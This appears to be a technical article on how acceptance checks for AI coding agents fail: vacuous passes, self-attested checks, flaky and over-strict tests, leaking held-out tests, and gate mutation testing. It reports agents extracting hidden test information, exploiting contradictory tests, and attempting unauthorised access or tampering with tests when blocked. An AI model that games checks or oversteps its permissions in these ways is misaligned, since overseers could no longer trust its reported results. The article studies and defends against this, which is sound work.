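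A reviewer also needs something to compare the work with. Zeng and colleagues describe a task to build a tool that reads debugging information from compiled programs. A successful agent compiled the same programs in two versions of the debugging format and compared the results. This comparison exposes an error that an agent in a failed run left in its code. Noticing that two outputs differ didn't require better judgement from either agent, but a separate reviewer with only the agent's own tests would not have had that evidence.

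### Held-out tests and how they leak

An agent can't fit its work directly to a test it never sees. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests reduced successful exploits to almost zero, although the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. The near-zero rate is weak evidence of whether the agents would behave honestly elsewhere, because an agent that doesn't know a test requires a wrong answer has no reason to give that answer.

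Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the held-out tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The added tests probably helped where the agent could combine the features but had no reason to try without them.

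Held-out tests can miss errors too. Zhao and colleagues point out that these tests are also finite, so a small difference between visible and held-out scores doesn't prove that a program is correct.

A more serious objection to held-out tests is that agents can sometimes obtain the tests or the answers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In Le and colleagues' study, one agent found the real fix with a web search, and another found an earlier fix with the same solution in the project's version history. A sensible developer would also search the history, so the fault lay with the benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Le and colleagues identified nine problems and reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and all five of those built for agents left at least one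 of the problems unsolved.

Held-out tests can leak even if nobody sees them. Each time someone uses the score to choose between versions, the choice favours versions that happen to suit those tests. Suppose a team has 100 held-out tests and 20 versions of an agent's program, each of which is correct on 70% of all possible cases. If the versions fail independently, the best of them will score about 78% on average, through luck alone. Its expected score on new tests is still 70%. Held-out tests also leak if a harness sends work back for failing one, because that test is then part of the gate.

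The leak is usually gradual, so a reused set can still be informative for a while, depending on how often someone has acted on its results. Qin and colleagues' office checks helped much more on the tasks used to develop them than on those set aside, which illustrates why the two groups of tasks are worth keeping separate.

Tests are harder to memorize when they change. For their speed tasks, Zeng and colleagues generate the inputs at grading time, using one set to check correctness and another to measure speed. They also alter the tests in some public official suites so that the expected answers are new. This protects against stored answers, but the altered tests still cover the same features, so a gap in the original suite may remain.

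The invoicing business has an easier option, because it has years of invoices. After the session, someone can pick a month that none of the checks used, run the export and compare the result with the invoices that customers received. If the comparison fails and the agent sees why, the business should pick a different month for the next test.

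## How can a check pass without testing anything, and how is that found?

A check can pass without testing anything if its command returns the wrong exit code, the thing it examines is missing, or the program under test supplies the answer. People rarely notice, since a pass gives them no reason to look. The best way to find such checks is to damage the work deliberately and see which checks still pass.

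### Exit codes that hide a failure

Suppose the invoicing business wants a log of its test run:

```bash
python -m pytest /srv/checks/tests | tee /tmp/tests.log
```

In Bash, a pipeline normally returns the exit code of its last command. If a check pipes test output into `tee`, which copies its input to a file and succeeds, the check exits with 0 even when tests fail. `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails, but it can also make a check fail when it should pass. For example, `grep -q` stops reading at its first match, and a program that is still printing at that point may end with an error, so the pipeline can fail even though `grep` found a match.

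The four invoicing commands have a related weakness. `diff` reads the export through the `<( )` notation and doesn't receive the exit codes of commands that run there, so an export command that printed every March invoice correctly and then crashed would pass the first two checks. Saving the export to a file first, and stopping if that step fails, would fix this.

A fallback can also hide a failure:

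```bash
./invoices validate march.csv || echo "validation reported problems"
```

If a validation command is followed by `|| echo`, the line always exits with 0, because `echo` runs when the validation fails, and `echo` succeeds. People write fallbacks like this to keep a minor failure from stopping a long script, but if someone later uses the line as a check, it passes even when the validation fails. A closing `echo "Tests finished"` can have the same effect, because a script normally returns the exit code of its last command.

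Some test runners succeed when they find no tests:

```bash
go test -run TestExprot ./...
```

If a misspelled test name matches no tests, Go prints a warning and exits with 0. `pytest` exits with 5 if it finds no tests, but with 0 if it finds some and skips them all. Before Python 3.12, the built-in `unittest` exited with 0 when it found no tests. A check can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of passed tests.

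A check can also test an old version of the work:

```bash
make ; ./run-tests
```

If the check is `make; run-tests` and `make` fails to compile the program, the previous version may still be on the disk, and `run-tests` will test that instead. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` prevents this. A check that reads a saved results file can also end up judging old work, because the file may come from a run before the agent's last edit.

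Agents also seem to handle outdated evidence badly. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 17 coding systems continue from the same saved point with and without a change to the task or its environment. In 10 of the 120 scenarios, the change made earlier evidence out of date, and the agent had to obtain new evidence before editing further or accepting the work. Credit normally required success both with and without the change, and no system earned any in these 10 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, the best system, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations across the whole benchmark. The zero scores could also mean that the benchmark required evidence the agents had no reason to think they needed.

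A program can find some of these faults by reading the test code. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch, has rules that flag tests that only check for exit code 0, catch an error and ignore it, or write the file they then use as the expected result. Another rule flags tests with no assertions, the statements that fail when a condition is false. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), the test files that agents write contain more statements that print values than check them. A file that only prints values exits with 0 unless it crashes.

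### A check that an empty file passes

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a catalogue of 69 tasks, each with its own gate. In one task, the agent has to repair a ledger whose transactions don't reconcile. The original gate tested two conditions:

- The debits equal the credits.
- Every transaction has a category.

An empty ledger meets both conditions, because its debits and credits are both zero and it contains no transaction without a category. An agent could pass on its first attempt by deleting every row. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't enforce this. Requiring the check to fail before the work starts wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the ledger didn't balance at the start and the gate correctly failed.

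The ledger gate was a vacuous check because an empty ledger satisfied it. Another gate in the catalogue, meant to catch invented legal citations, could itself produce an empty set of citations to check. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a list of known law reporters (the series that publish court decisions), then looked up every citation that matched. The researchers gave it an invented case, *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100. The list didn't include the reporter F.3d, so the search found no citations and the gate passed without looking anything up. The gate was more likely to skip invented citations than real ones, because invented ones are more likely to name a reporter that isn't on the list.

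Reviewing the ledger gate line by line wouldn't reveal the fault, because each condition is a correct requirement. The fault arises because, in logic, a statement about every member of a set is true if the set is empty. In Python, `all([])` returns `True`. A reviewer would have to think to ask what happens when there are no transactions, because no line of the gate refers to that case.

The fault takes two forms in test code:

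```python
# Form 1: no assertion runs if there are no transactions
for t in transactions:
    assert t.category

# Form 2: the assertion runs, but on an empty list
bad = [t for t in transactions if not t.category]
assert not bad
```

A Form 2 check can pass without testing anything, even though its assertion always runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched the 2,811 test functions that guard their own harness and found 14 with this fault. Three were security tests, including one meant to confirm that no tool accepts a file path. All three still passed after the researchers disabled the code that registers the tools. The file-path test passed because there were no tools left to check. An author had written one of the 14 on a day spent fixing such faults in the catalogue. The search program initially missed Form 2.

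"Vacuous" comes from model checking, in which a program tests a formal description of a system against a stated property. Commercial model checkers look for vacuous passes automatically. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, no comparable tool exists for the handwritten commands and test suites used as gates. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any acceptance where the check skipped a comparison it should have made, which includes the test runner that finds no tests.

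### A check that takes its answer from the party it judges

Anthropic's feature list was a self-attested check because the agents recorded their own results. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a less obvious self-attested check in their own harness, which requires a reason with every passing verdict so that readers of the record can see why the work passed. The harness enforced this by calling `detail.strip()`, which removes the spaces around text, and rejecting the verdict if nothing was left.

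In Python, an object can have its own version of `strip`. A gate could return an empty reason whose `strip` always produced the text "looks-fine", and the harness would accept it. The session could then end as done with no explanation on record. The fix was to call Python's built-in version, `str.strip(detail)`, which the object can't replace.

A more common form of the problem appears in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks across several applications. Of its 135 accepted final checks, 76 originally referred only to values computed during the run. An agent could calculate a wrong amount in one application, copy it correctly into another, and pass such a check because the two amounts matched. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* tied the checks to values from a reference solution before using them.

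### Two remedies for the invoice export

A vacuous check needs a requirement that the work exists. Suppose someone writes the totals check in Python, with `expected` holding the amounts from `/srv/checks`:

```python
for row in export:
    assert row["total"] == expected[row["number"]]
```

An export without rows passes. Requiring at least one row would refuse the empty file, but an export with a single correct invoice would still pass. The check should require the full set:

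```python
assert expected
assert {row["number"] for row in export} == set(expected)
```

The first line matters because two empty sets are equal. For the same reason, the earlier `diff` commands start with `test -s`, which requires the reference file to be non-empty.

A self-attested check needs a value from outside the agent's control. Suppose the program also has a `count` command that reports the number of invoices in a month, and someone writes this check:

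```bash
test "$(./invoices export 2026-03 | tail -n +2 | wc -l)" -eq "$(./invoices count 2026-03)"
```

The agent can edit both commands. If both omit 31 March, both give 212 instead of 214, and the check passes. Requiring a non-empty export wouldn't help, because the export has 212 rows. The check has to compare the export with the protected list of invoice numbers. The Python loop does need the non-empty requirement, because it already uses protected amounts but never reads them when the export is empty.

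Checks that something is absent need particular care. Cancelled invoice 1190 must not appear in the March export, but a command that searches for it and passes if it finds nothing would also pass if the export printed nothing. A positive control, such as confirming that invoice 1187 does appear, would catch that failure. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build harnesses for coding agents, uses positive controls. For example, one test requires that a file outside the agent's workspace never appears in requests to the model. A harness whose reading tool never passes on any file would meet that requirement by accident, so a control confirms that the requirement is actually being tested. If the control fails, the benchmark records the related tests as failed, whatever their own results.

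### Testing a gate with damaged work

You can test a gate by changing copies of correct work in known ways and running the gate on each copy. The copies are called mutants, after mutation testing, which programmers have used since the 1970s to test their test suites. Huang and colleagues used the same idea in the replays they ran on their terminal tasks, leaving out a step. Some mutants should contain harmless changes, because otherwise a gate that rejected everything would look perfect.

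The table shows six mutants of a correct March export and how the invoicing commands treat them.

| Change to the export | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one invoice | Defective | Refused |
| Change one total by a cent | Defective | Refused |
| Remove every row | Defective | Refused |
| Blank every date and customer name | Defective | Accepted |
| Reorder the rows | Correct | Accepted |
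| Put quotation marks around every field | Correct | Refused |

The false-accept rate, α, is the share of defective exports that the gate accepts, and the false-reject rate, β, is the share of correct exports that it rejects. Of the six mutant exports here, the gate accepts one of the four defective ones and rejects one of the two correct ones. Six hand-picked mutants are far too few to estimate either rate, but they show that the gate makes both kinds of error.

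The middle column has to be filled in before the gate runs. In ordinary mutation testing, researchers compare the changes with the specification and exclude those that make no difference. If the tests are the gate, automating this step by excluding every mutant they don't detect would remove exactly the false accepts. In the table, it would drop the export with blank names, and the gate would appear to catch every defect. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this method gives α = 0 for any gate, however bad.

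Labels fixed in advance can still be wrong. In one of the researchers' tasks, someone created a mutant by changing an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled it defective. The gate correctly accepted it because the two numbers are equal. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have changed the gate to refuse a valid invoice.

A mutant can also make a test run forever. When Bhardwaj and colleagues undid one repair to see whether their tests would fail, the program went into an endless loop. Each run therefore needs a time limit, and a run that reaches it should be recorded separately from passes and failures.

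### Mutants from a program and from agents

Bhardwaj and colleagues built their mutants in two tiers. For the first, a program changed work that the gates had already accepted. Its destructive changes emptied a file or replaced its contents with spaces or filler text. The program produced 171 defective mutants and 62 that should still pass, across 57 of the 69 tasks.

The program must not be able to tailor its changes to the gates. An automatic test reads the program's source code and fails if any part imports a gate, reads a gate's source file, treats a task differently because of its name, or starts another program. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't remove what the program's authors remember about the gates they wrote.

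A program that changes one file at a time can't test requirements about how two files relate, such as whether each module has its own test. For the second tier, the researchers therefore gave five agents a task's instruction, its description and a piece of accepted work, but not the gate, and asked them for changes that met the wording of the requirement but defeated its purpose. The agents produced 38 mutants for 10 tasks, which exposed 16 defects in the gates. In one mutant, a confidentiality agreement kept a required heading, but the text beneath it cancelled the obligation. In another, the agent got past a search for exposed passwords by renaming `password` to `passwd`. Others deleted an offending item instead of correcting it.

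### From 47 defects to none, and then to 23%

The catalogue had passed review and shipped before these measurements, which found 47 defects in its gates. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as vacuous, but their own breakdown doesn't support this:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted defective work | 20 |
| Still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Refused the work but reported that it couldn't judge it | 11 |
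| Refused correct work | 2 |

In at most 34 of the 47, a gate accepted something it should have refused, and some of those mutants weren't empty. The confidentiality agreement, for example, contained incorrect text.

The measuring program had a vacuous check too. At first the program covered only 34 tasks, because its code for locating gates recognised only one kind and silently skipped the others. A separate check was supposed to catch tasks left out without good reason, but it relied on the same code and missed them. The researchers found the empty-ledger fault only after they fixed this and coverage rose to 57 tasks.

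After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 defective mutants from the two tiers, and they refused none of the 62 correct ones. When a gate makes no errors on *n* mutants, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers used is:

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For *n* = 209, the bound is 1.8%. It applies only to the same kinds of damage, and the researchers had already used these mutants to find and repair the defects. They therefore left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of mutant that keeps a file's structure but removes its content, such as a document with headings but no text, or a program with empty functions.

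The gates accepted 21 of the 67 new mutants. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed those 21 and decided that seven weren't defective. One task, for instance, required that tests contain no fixed waiting times. Emptying the tests removed the waiting times, so the gate was right to accept the result. Without those seven, the gates accepted 14 of 60 defective mutants, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

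Excluding the seven mutants seems justified, but the researchers reviewed their labels because the gates had accepted them. The exclusions therefore depended on the gates' verdicts, which the design was meant to prevent. If some of the refused mutants also had wrong labels, removing them would reduce the 60 and raise the rate.

In ten of the 14 cases, the gate tested a condition on every item of a list that was now empty. Three others came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier fixed a gate for technical runbooks that accepted seven headings with nothing beneath them, but they hadn't fixed the gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements, which had the same fault. The original mutants couldn't expose it because they deleted the headings too, and the gates correctly rejected documents without headings.

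### What a reused set of mutants can show

The gates accepted none of the old mutants and later accepted 23.3% of the new ones, although the gates themselves had not become any worse. Once a team has repaired its gates until they catch every mutant in a set, that set can still reveal when someone undoes a repair, but it no longer estimates what the gates miss. More mutants of the same kinds wouldn't change this, so a fresh estimate needs a different kind of damage. The team should record the result before repairing anything.

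The 23.3% isn't the rate at which these gates would accept real mistakes either. A gate's overall α depends on how often the agent makes each kind of mistake:

α = *w*₁α₁ + *w*₂α₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the share of the agent's defective work with the first kind of damage, and α₁ is the share of that work the gates accept. If files with structure but no content made up 10% of the agent's defective work, and the gates caught everything else, α would be 0.1 × 23.3%, or about 2.3%. If such files made up half, α would be about 12%. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't know these shares for real agents, so neither the zero nor the 23.3% can be used as α in the earlier formula for how far to trust a pass.

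*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a similar concern, that easy mutants can make a check look more reliable than it is. In a first trial, the checks rejected obvious damage, so the researchers wrote harder mutants, including numbers just inside and just outside the permitted error. After confirming that the mutants worked as intended, they stopped changing the program that produced them and ran the main trial on 100 tasks they hadn't used before. The invoicing business could similarly change a total by one cent instead of deleting the file.

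### Measurements on other people's gates

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the tasks, the gates, the repairs and the program that made most of the mutants. They have released the code and the mutants, so others can repeat the measurement. The closest comparisons so far come from researchers who tested different gates.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official checks of benchmarks built by others. It examined 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of them, all in the airline domain. In these tasks the correct response changes nothing in the database, for example because the customer isn't entitled to what they ask for, and the check doesn't examine what the agent says. The check would still fail an agent that made a forbidden change, but it can't distinguish a proper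 refusal from silence. Advani's count of false successes may therefore miss some in airline tasks.

On another 33 of the 146 tasks, the check passed the simplest test for vacuity, which is to reject an agent that does nothing, but it also accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On average, these checks caught 53% of such solutions.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better, although the first count looked worse. Its official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, or 33%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined these 44 by hand and found that ten were defective. The other 34 still met every requirement, often because the alteration had removed only a printed message or a redundant check. If all 89 solutions that the tests refused were defective, the false-accept rate was 10 of 99 defective solutions, or about 10% rather than 33%.

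*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* also changed values during its runs, for example by shifting a date or leaving out a fee. Its checks and comparisons of what each run wrote caught 11,928 of these changes and missed 5,929, about a third. Some of the missed changes may not have affected the result, so the share of real defects missed could be lower.

These rates can't be averaged into a general α for acceptance checks, because each study chose its own kinds of damage. But they show that faulty gates occur in more than one research group's code.

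### Faults that damaged work can't reveal

The mutants change the agent's work, so they can't expose every fault in the code that judges it. For example, none of Bhardwaj and colleagues' mutants could have revealed the empty reason with its own `strip`. They found that fault and two other self-attested checks after asking two commercial agents to audit the harness, which those agents hadn't written. The audit shows that such faults exist but not how common they are, because nobody knows what the auditors missed.

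One way to test for self-attestation is to substitute a program that reports false results. For the invoice export, this could be a program that prints a single March invoice and reports a count of 1. The check that compares the export with the program's own count would accept it, which reveals the fault, while the check that uses the protected list would reject it.

Another approach is to damage the checks instead of the work. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write checks for agents' tasks, altered its own reference checks in 1,410 ways. It kept a task only if each altered check gave a different verdict from the original on at least one test case. All 222 remaining tasks were selected for meeting this condition, so the perfect score isn't a finding about checks in general.

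The invoicing business can do the same by removing one of its four commands and running the six mutants again. Without the totals command, the gate accepts the export with a total off by a cent, so the mutants do test that command. Removing the command for an empty month changes none of the results, so the business needs another mutant to test it, such as a program that prints last month's invoices when the requested month has none.

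## What happens when correct work fails the check, or nothing can pass it?

When correct work fails the check, a completion gate sends the agent back to fix something that isn't broken. When no work can pass the check, for example because the agent lacks permission to edit the source code, the agent may keep trying until its budget runs out. In the largest study so far, giving agents an accepted way to hand the task to a person greatly reduced this, although a few agents then gave up on tasks they could have finished.

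### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code, for example because it depends on timing, random values or files left over from an earlier run. Even rare failures matter, because a gate usually requires every test to pass. Suppose a suite has 200 tests and each fails spuriously once in a thousand runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that correct work passes the whole suite is:

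0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

The gate therefore rejects about 18% of correct attempts (a false-reject rate, β, of 0.18). A developer who ran any one of these tests a hundred times would probably never see it fail.

About 63,000 tests at Google had a flaky run in one week, according to a 2017 post on the Google Testing Blog. That was less than 2% of the company's tests, but it still slowed engineers down. Larger tests were much more likely to be flaky, which is a problem for acceptance checks because a check on a whole feature tends to be large.

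A spurious failure gives the agent an error message about code that works. If the agent tries to stop again without changing anything, the gate in this example accepts the work 82% of the time. The agent may instead rewrite the code named in the message and introduce a real defect. A harness can detect some of these cases by storing a hash of the files with each verdict. If the verdict changes but the files don't, the check or the program's behaviour is unstable.

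### Why rerunning until the tests pass is risky

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed suite and accept the work if any run passes. If the runs are independent, allowing *k* of them has these effects on the false-reject rate and the false-accept rate:

β becomes β^*k*, and α becomes 1 − (1 − α)^*k*

The check still catches a defect that makes a test fail every time, but it can miss one that appears only sometimes. Suppose the invoicing program loses an invoice in half of its runs, and one of the 200 tests catches this whenever it happens.

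| Rule for accepting the work | Correct export refused | Export with the occasional defect accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The suite passes once, in a single run | 18% | 41% |
| The suite passes at least once in three runs | 0.6% | 79% |
| The suite passes in all three runs | 45% | 7% |

Rerunning until the tests pass almost eliminates false rejects but nearly doubles the chance of accepting the defect. Requiring three passes in a row makes accepting the defect less likely but false rejects more likely. Neither rule makes the test better at distinguishing a fault in the program from a fault in the test.

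Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. A Google Testing Blog post (2016) pointed out that this encouraged developers to ignore flakiness, and that a 15-minute test took 45 minutes to report a real failure. When a reader asked how often real bugs caused flaky tests, its author replied that Google didn't keep an accurate count.

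Three runs of a four-minute suite would also exceed Claude Code's default time limit for stop hooks, so the agent could stop without a pass or fail result.

It's better to find flaky tests before the session. Running the suite repeatedly on work known to be correct is more reliable than reading the tests' code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that the code often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky. Twenty runs of the 200-test suite would produce about four spurious failures on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. Someone can then repair the tests that failed or remove them from the gate.

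Tests written by agents may need this more. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic analysis of test code flagged agents' tests as potentially flaky about 1.4 times as often as tests written by people. The clearest differences were in the use of random values and files. These flags come from reading the code, so they don't confirm that a test is flaky.

### Tests that demand more than the task

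An over-strict check rejects correct work every time, so rerunning it doesn't help. It may require a particular function name, message or format that the instruction doesn't mention.

Much of the evidence comes from two audits by OpenAI. The first, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. The tests enforced details of one particular solution in 35.5%, and tested functions that the description didn't ask for in another 18.8%.

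One task was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would show the types written in the code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers had written for their own fix. This name wasn't in the task description, so any solution without a function of that name failed before the tests could check its behaviour. Another task was to fix one bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

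OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for o3, and the 59.4% is a share of those. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

Such tests can favour a model that has memorised the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

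OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and in July 2026 published an audit of that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review, agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

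The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project. The instruction specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instruction failed.

The 30% includes tasks whose tests are too weak and let defective work pass, so it isn't a false-reject rate. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Some broken tasks can also still be passed, since the best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark. But neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter let through, so both may have missed some broken ones.

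Over-strict tests do less harm in a completion gate that returns error messages. An agent that sees that `get_annotation` is missing can add it and try again, although this takes an extra attempt and may leave a pointless function in the code. But in the OpenLibrary task, the agent could pass only by disobeying the instruction, so a gate with that test would reject the correct version and accept the wrong one.

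### A better agent makes more refusals wrong

The share of rejections that are wrong depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a gate rejects 18% of correct exports and 80% of defective ones. If an agent gets 60 of 100 exports right, the gate rejects about 11 correct exports and 32 defective ones, so about a quarter of the rejections are wrong. If a better agent gets 95 right, the same gate rejects about 17 correct exports and 4 defective ones, so about four in five rejections are wrong.

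Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that as agents improve, faults in benchmark tasks cause a growing share of the agents' remaining failures. They repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. For 141 of the 480, the main problem was that the tests required something the instruction didn't state. In 16 others, the list of required tests named a whole file, so one unrelated or flaky failure in that file was enough to reject a correct solution.

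Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The repairs also added missing details to many instructions and removed 89 tasks, so this score doesn't mean that nearly all its earlier failures were the benchmark's fault.

### When the check runs in the wrong environment

Correct work can fail because the computer that runs the check lacks something the work needs. For security, evaluators often disconnect that computer from the internet and supply the required software packages in advance. If they choose the packages by looking at one reference solution, another correct solution may need a package that isn't there.

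Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using solutions written in Go that had already passed the official tests. They selected tasks where the reference solution changed a package version. When only the reference solution's packages were available, 6 of 15 accepted solutions failed all three runs. All six passed every run once their missing packages were available. On one task, solutions from three different models each used a package version that the reference solution didn't include.

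Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they were at risk, so the rate of 6 in 15 doesn't show how common the problem is. In their main sample, cutting off the network caused no rejections among 59 accepted Go solutions. They also reran 1,929 archived evaluations of a self-improving coding agent, and the same version still came out best. A fault that affects few verdicts may not change a ranking, but it can still keep a session from ending.

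### Loosening a check without letting defects through

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two models whether a task's tests would accept every correct fix by a competent developer who had seen only the instruction. Both models saw a problem in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Relaxing an over-strict check can let more correct work pass, but it can also let wrong work pass.

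Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the new ones. They also made the model loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. The difference suggests that many flagged tests were too strict, but the 29% suggests that some of the 61% passed only because the new tests were weaker.

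When a test required behaviour that the instruction left out, Dan and colleagues instead added the requirement to the instruction and left the test unchanged. If the test depended on how the reference solution happened to work, they discarded the task, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the edited instruction. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if that program passed.

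*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents, and also required a working example before calling a test too strict. An agent wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of two model families judged reasonable, and both families agreed on 963 of those tasks. Running the tests can prove that they reject a fix but not that the fix is reasonable, so these counts still depend on the models' judgement.

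The invoicing business can test its checks in the same way, by giving the instruction without the checks to a different agent and running the checks on the result. If the totals check rejects that export only because of quotation marks, the business has to find out whether its tax adviser's software accepts them. If it does, the check should too. Otherwise, the instruction should prohibit them.

### Tasks that the agent can't complete

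An agent can't pass even a perfect check if something prevents it from doing the work. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench to study what agents do in that situation. The benchmark adds 12 kinds of blocker, such as a read-only disk, to 102 Python program repair tasks. Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 recorded runs of up to 80 steps each.

| Type of blocker | Number of kinds | Example | What the agent should do |
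|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent can't edit the source code | Ask for outside help |
| Obstacle to testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and report it as unverified |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A command fails once, then works | Try again |
| Missing bug | 1 | The program already works correctly | Report that there is nothing to fix |

Not every blocker calls for a handoff, so an agent can't do well by always asking for help or by never asking.

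For each blocker except the temporary faults, Chen and colleagues defined in advance what counts as enough evidence. For example, if the source code is protected, the agent must have an edit refused and also either see that another user owns the file or try and fail to change its permissions. A program then finds the step at which the agent has this evidence. The program doesn't show whether the agent drew the right conclusion.

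In 98.6% of the runs with a lasting barrier, agents gathered enough evidence that they needed help, typically within the first eight steps. Yet in 33.5% of these runs they used up the whole budget. In some runs they also tried to get access they hadn't been given or interfered with the tests. Every such action that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had this evidence.

They then gave agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them to use it for lasting problems they couldn't solve themselves. The table compares 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both with and without the tool, so the 34.0% here differs slightly from the 33.5% for all runs.

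| Measure | Without the handoff tool | With the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average number of tool calls after the evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an undesired action after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The fall in undesired actions may be partly due to shorter runs, which leave less time for them. The counts also include attempts that the system refused, so they don't measure actual damage.

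The averages depend heavily on which models were tested. Without the tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget in 90% of the runs with a lasting barrier, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 87%. The two GPT-5.6 models never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted an undesired action in 18% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 5%.

### What this implies for a gate that accepts only a pass

Even without the handoff tool, agents in ImpasseBench could finish honestly by marking the work as unverified. They did this in 51.1% of the runs with a lasting barrier. A gate that accepts only a pass would reject all of those endings and prompt the agent to continue, although its report was correct and it had no way to pass the check.

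This may increase the pressure to persist, and so the risk of undesired actions. That is an inference, because ImpasseBench didn't test exit-code gates, but two earlier results support it. Agents did far more work after Zhang and colleagues' blanket rejections, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 exploited contradictory tests much less often when it could ask for help. However, a gate with a strict limit on attempts might end a hopeless session sooner than an 80-step budget would, and models that stop readily might just repeat their report after each refusal.

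A third of the runs used up the budget even though agents could have ended them honestly by marking their work as unverified. The explicit tool and its instruction helped, but Chen and colleagues introduced them together, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more.

Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of its runs with a lasting barrier. In a separate experiment with this model, Chen and colleagues added a program that checked for signs of certain barriers and reminded the agent to consider what it could still do. The handoff rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each handoff, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued. The share of tasks it solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, so asking for help often led to finished work. On tasks without a barrier, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without the reminders and 49.0% with them, but the sample was too small to rule out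 a drop of several percentage points.

### Handing over too early

An agent that can hand over a task may do so when it should have tried again. Chen and colleagues tested this with a fault that cleared after two failed tool calls. Agents with the handoff tool gave up in 10 of 816 such runs. In all ten, the agent had saved no changes and failed the tests.

Nine of the ten runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate across both kinds of temporary fault fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although that drop could be due to chance. All nine were among the 15 runs in which its file editor failed first. When the shell failed first, Terra kept going in all 87 runs. Several runs by Terra and Kimi K2.5 still succeeded after an editor failure, some by editing the file through the shell.

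Across all eight models, success on this fault fell only from 60.0% to 59.1%, so early handoffs did little harm in this experiment. A longer-lasting fault might have caused more of them. Chen and colleagues also told agents to use the tool only for lasting technical problems. An agent allowed to hand over any task it found difficult might do so more often.

### Adding a handoff to the invoicing gate

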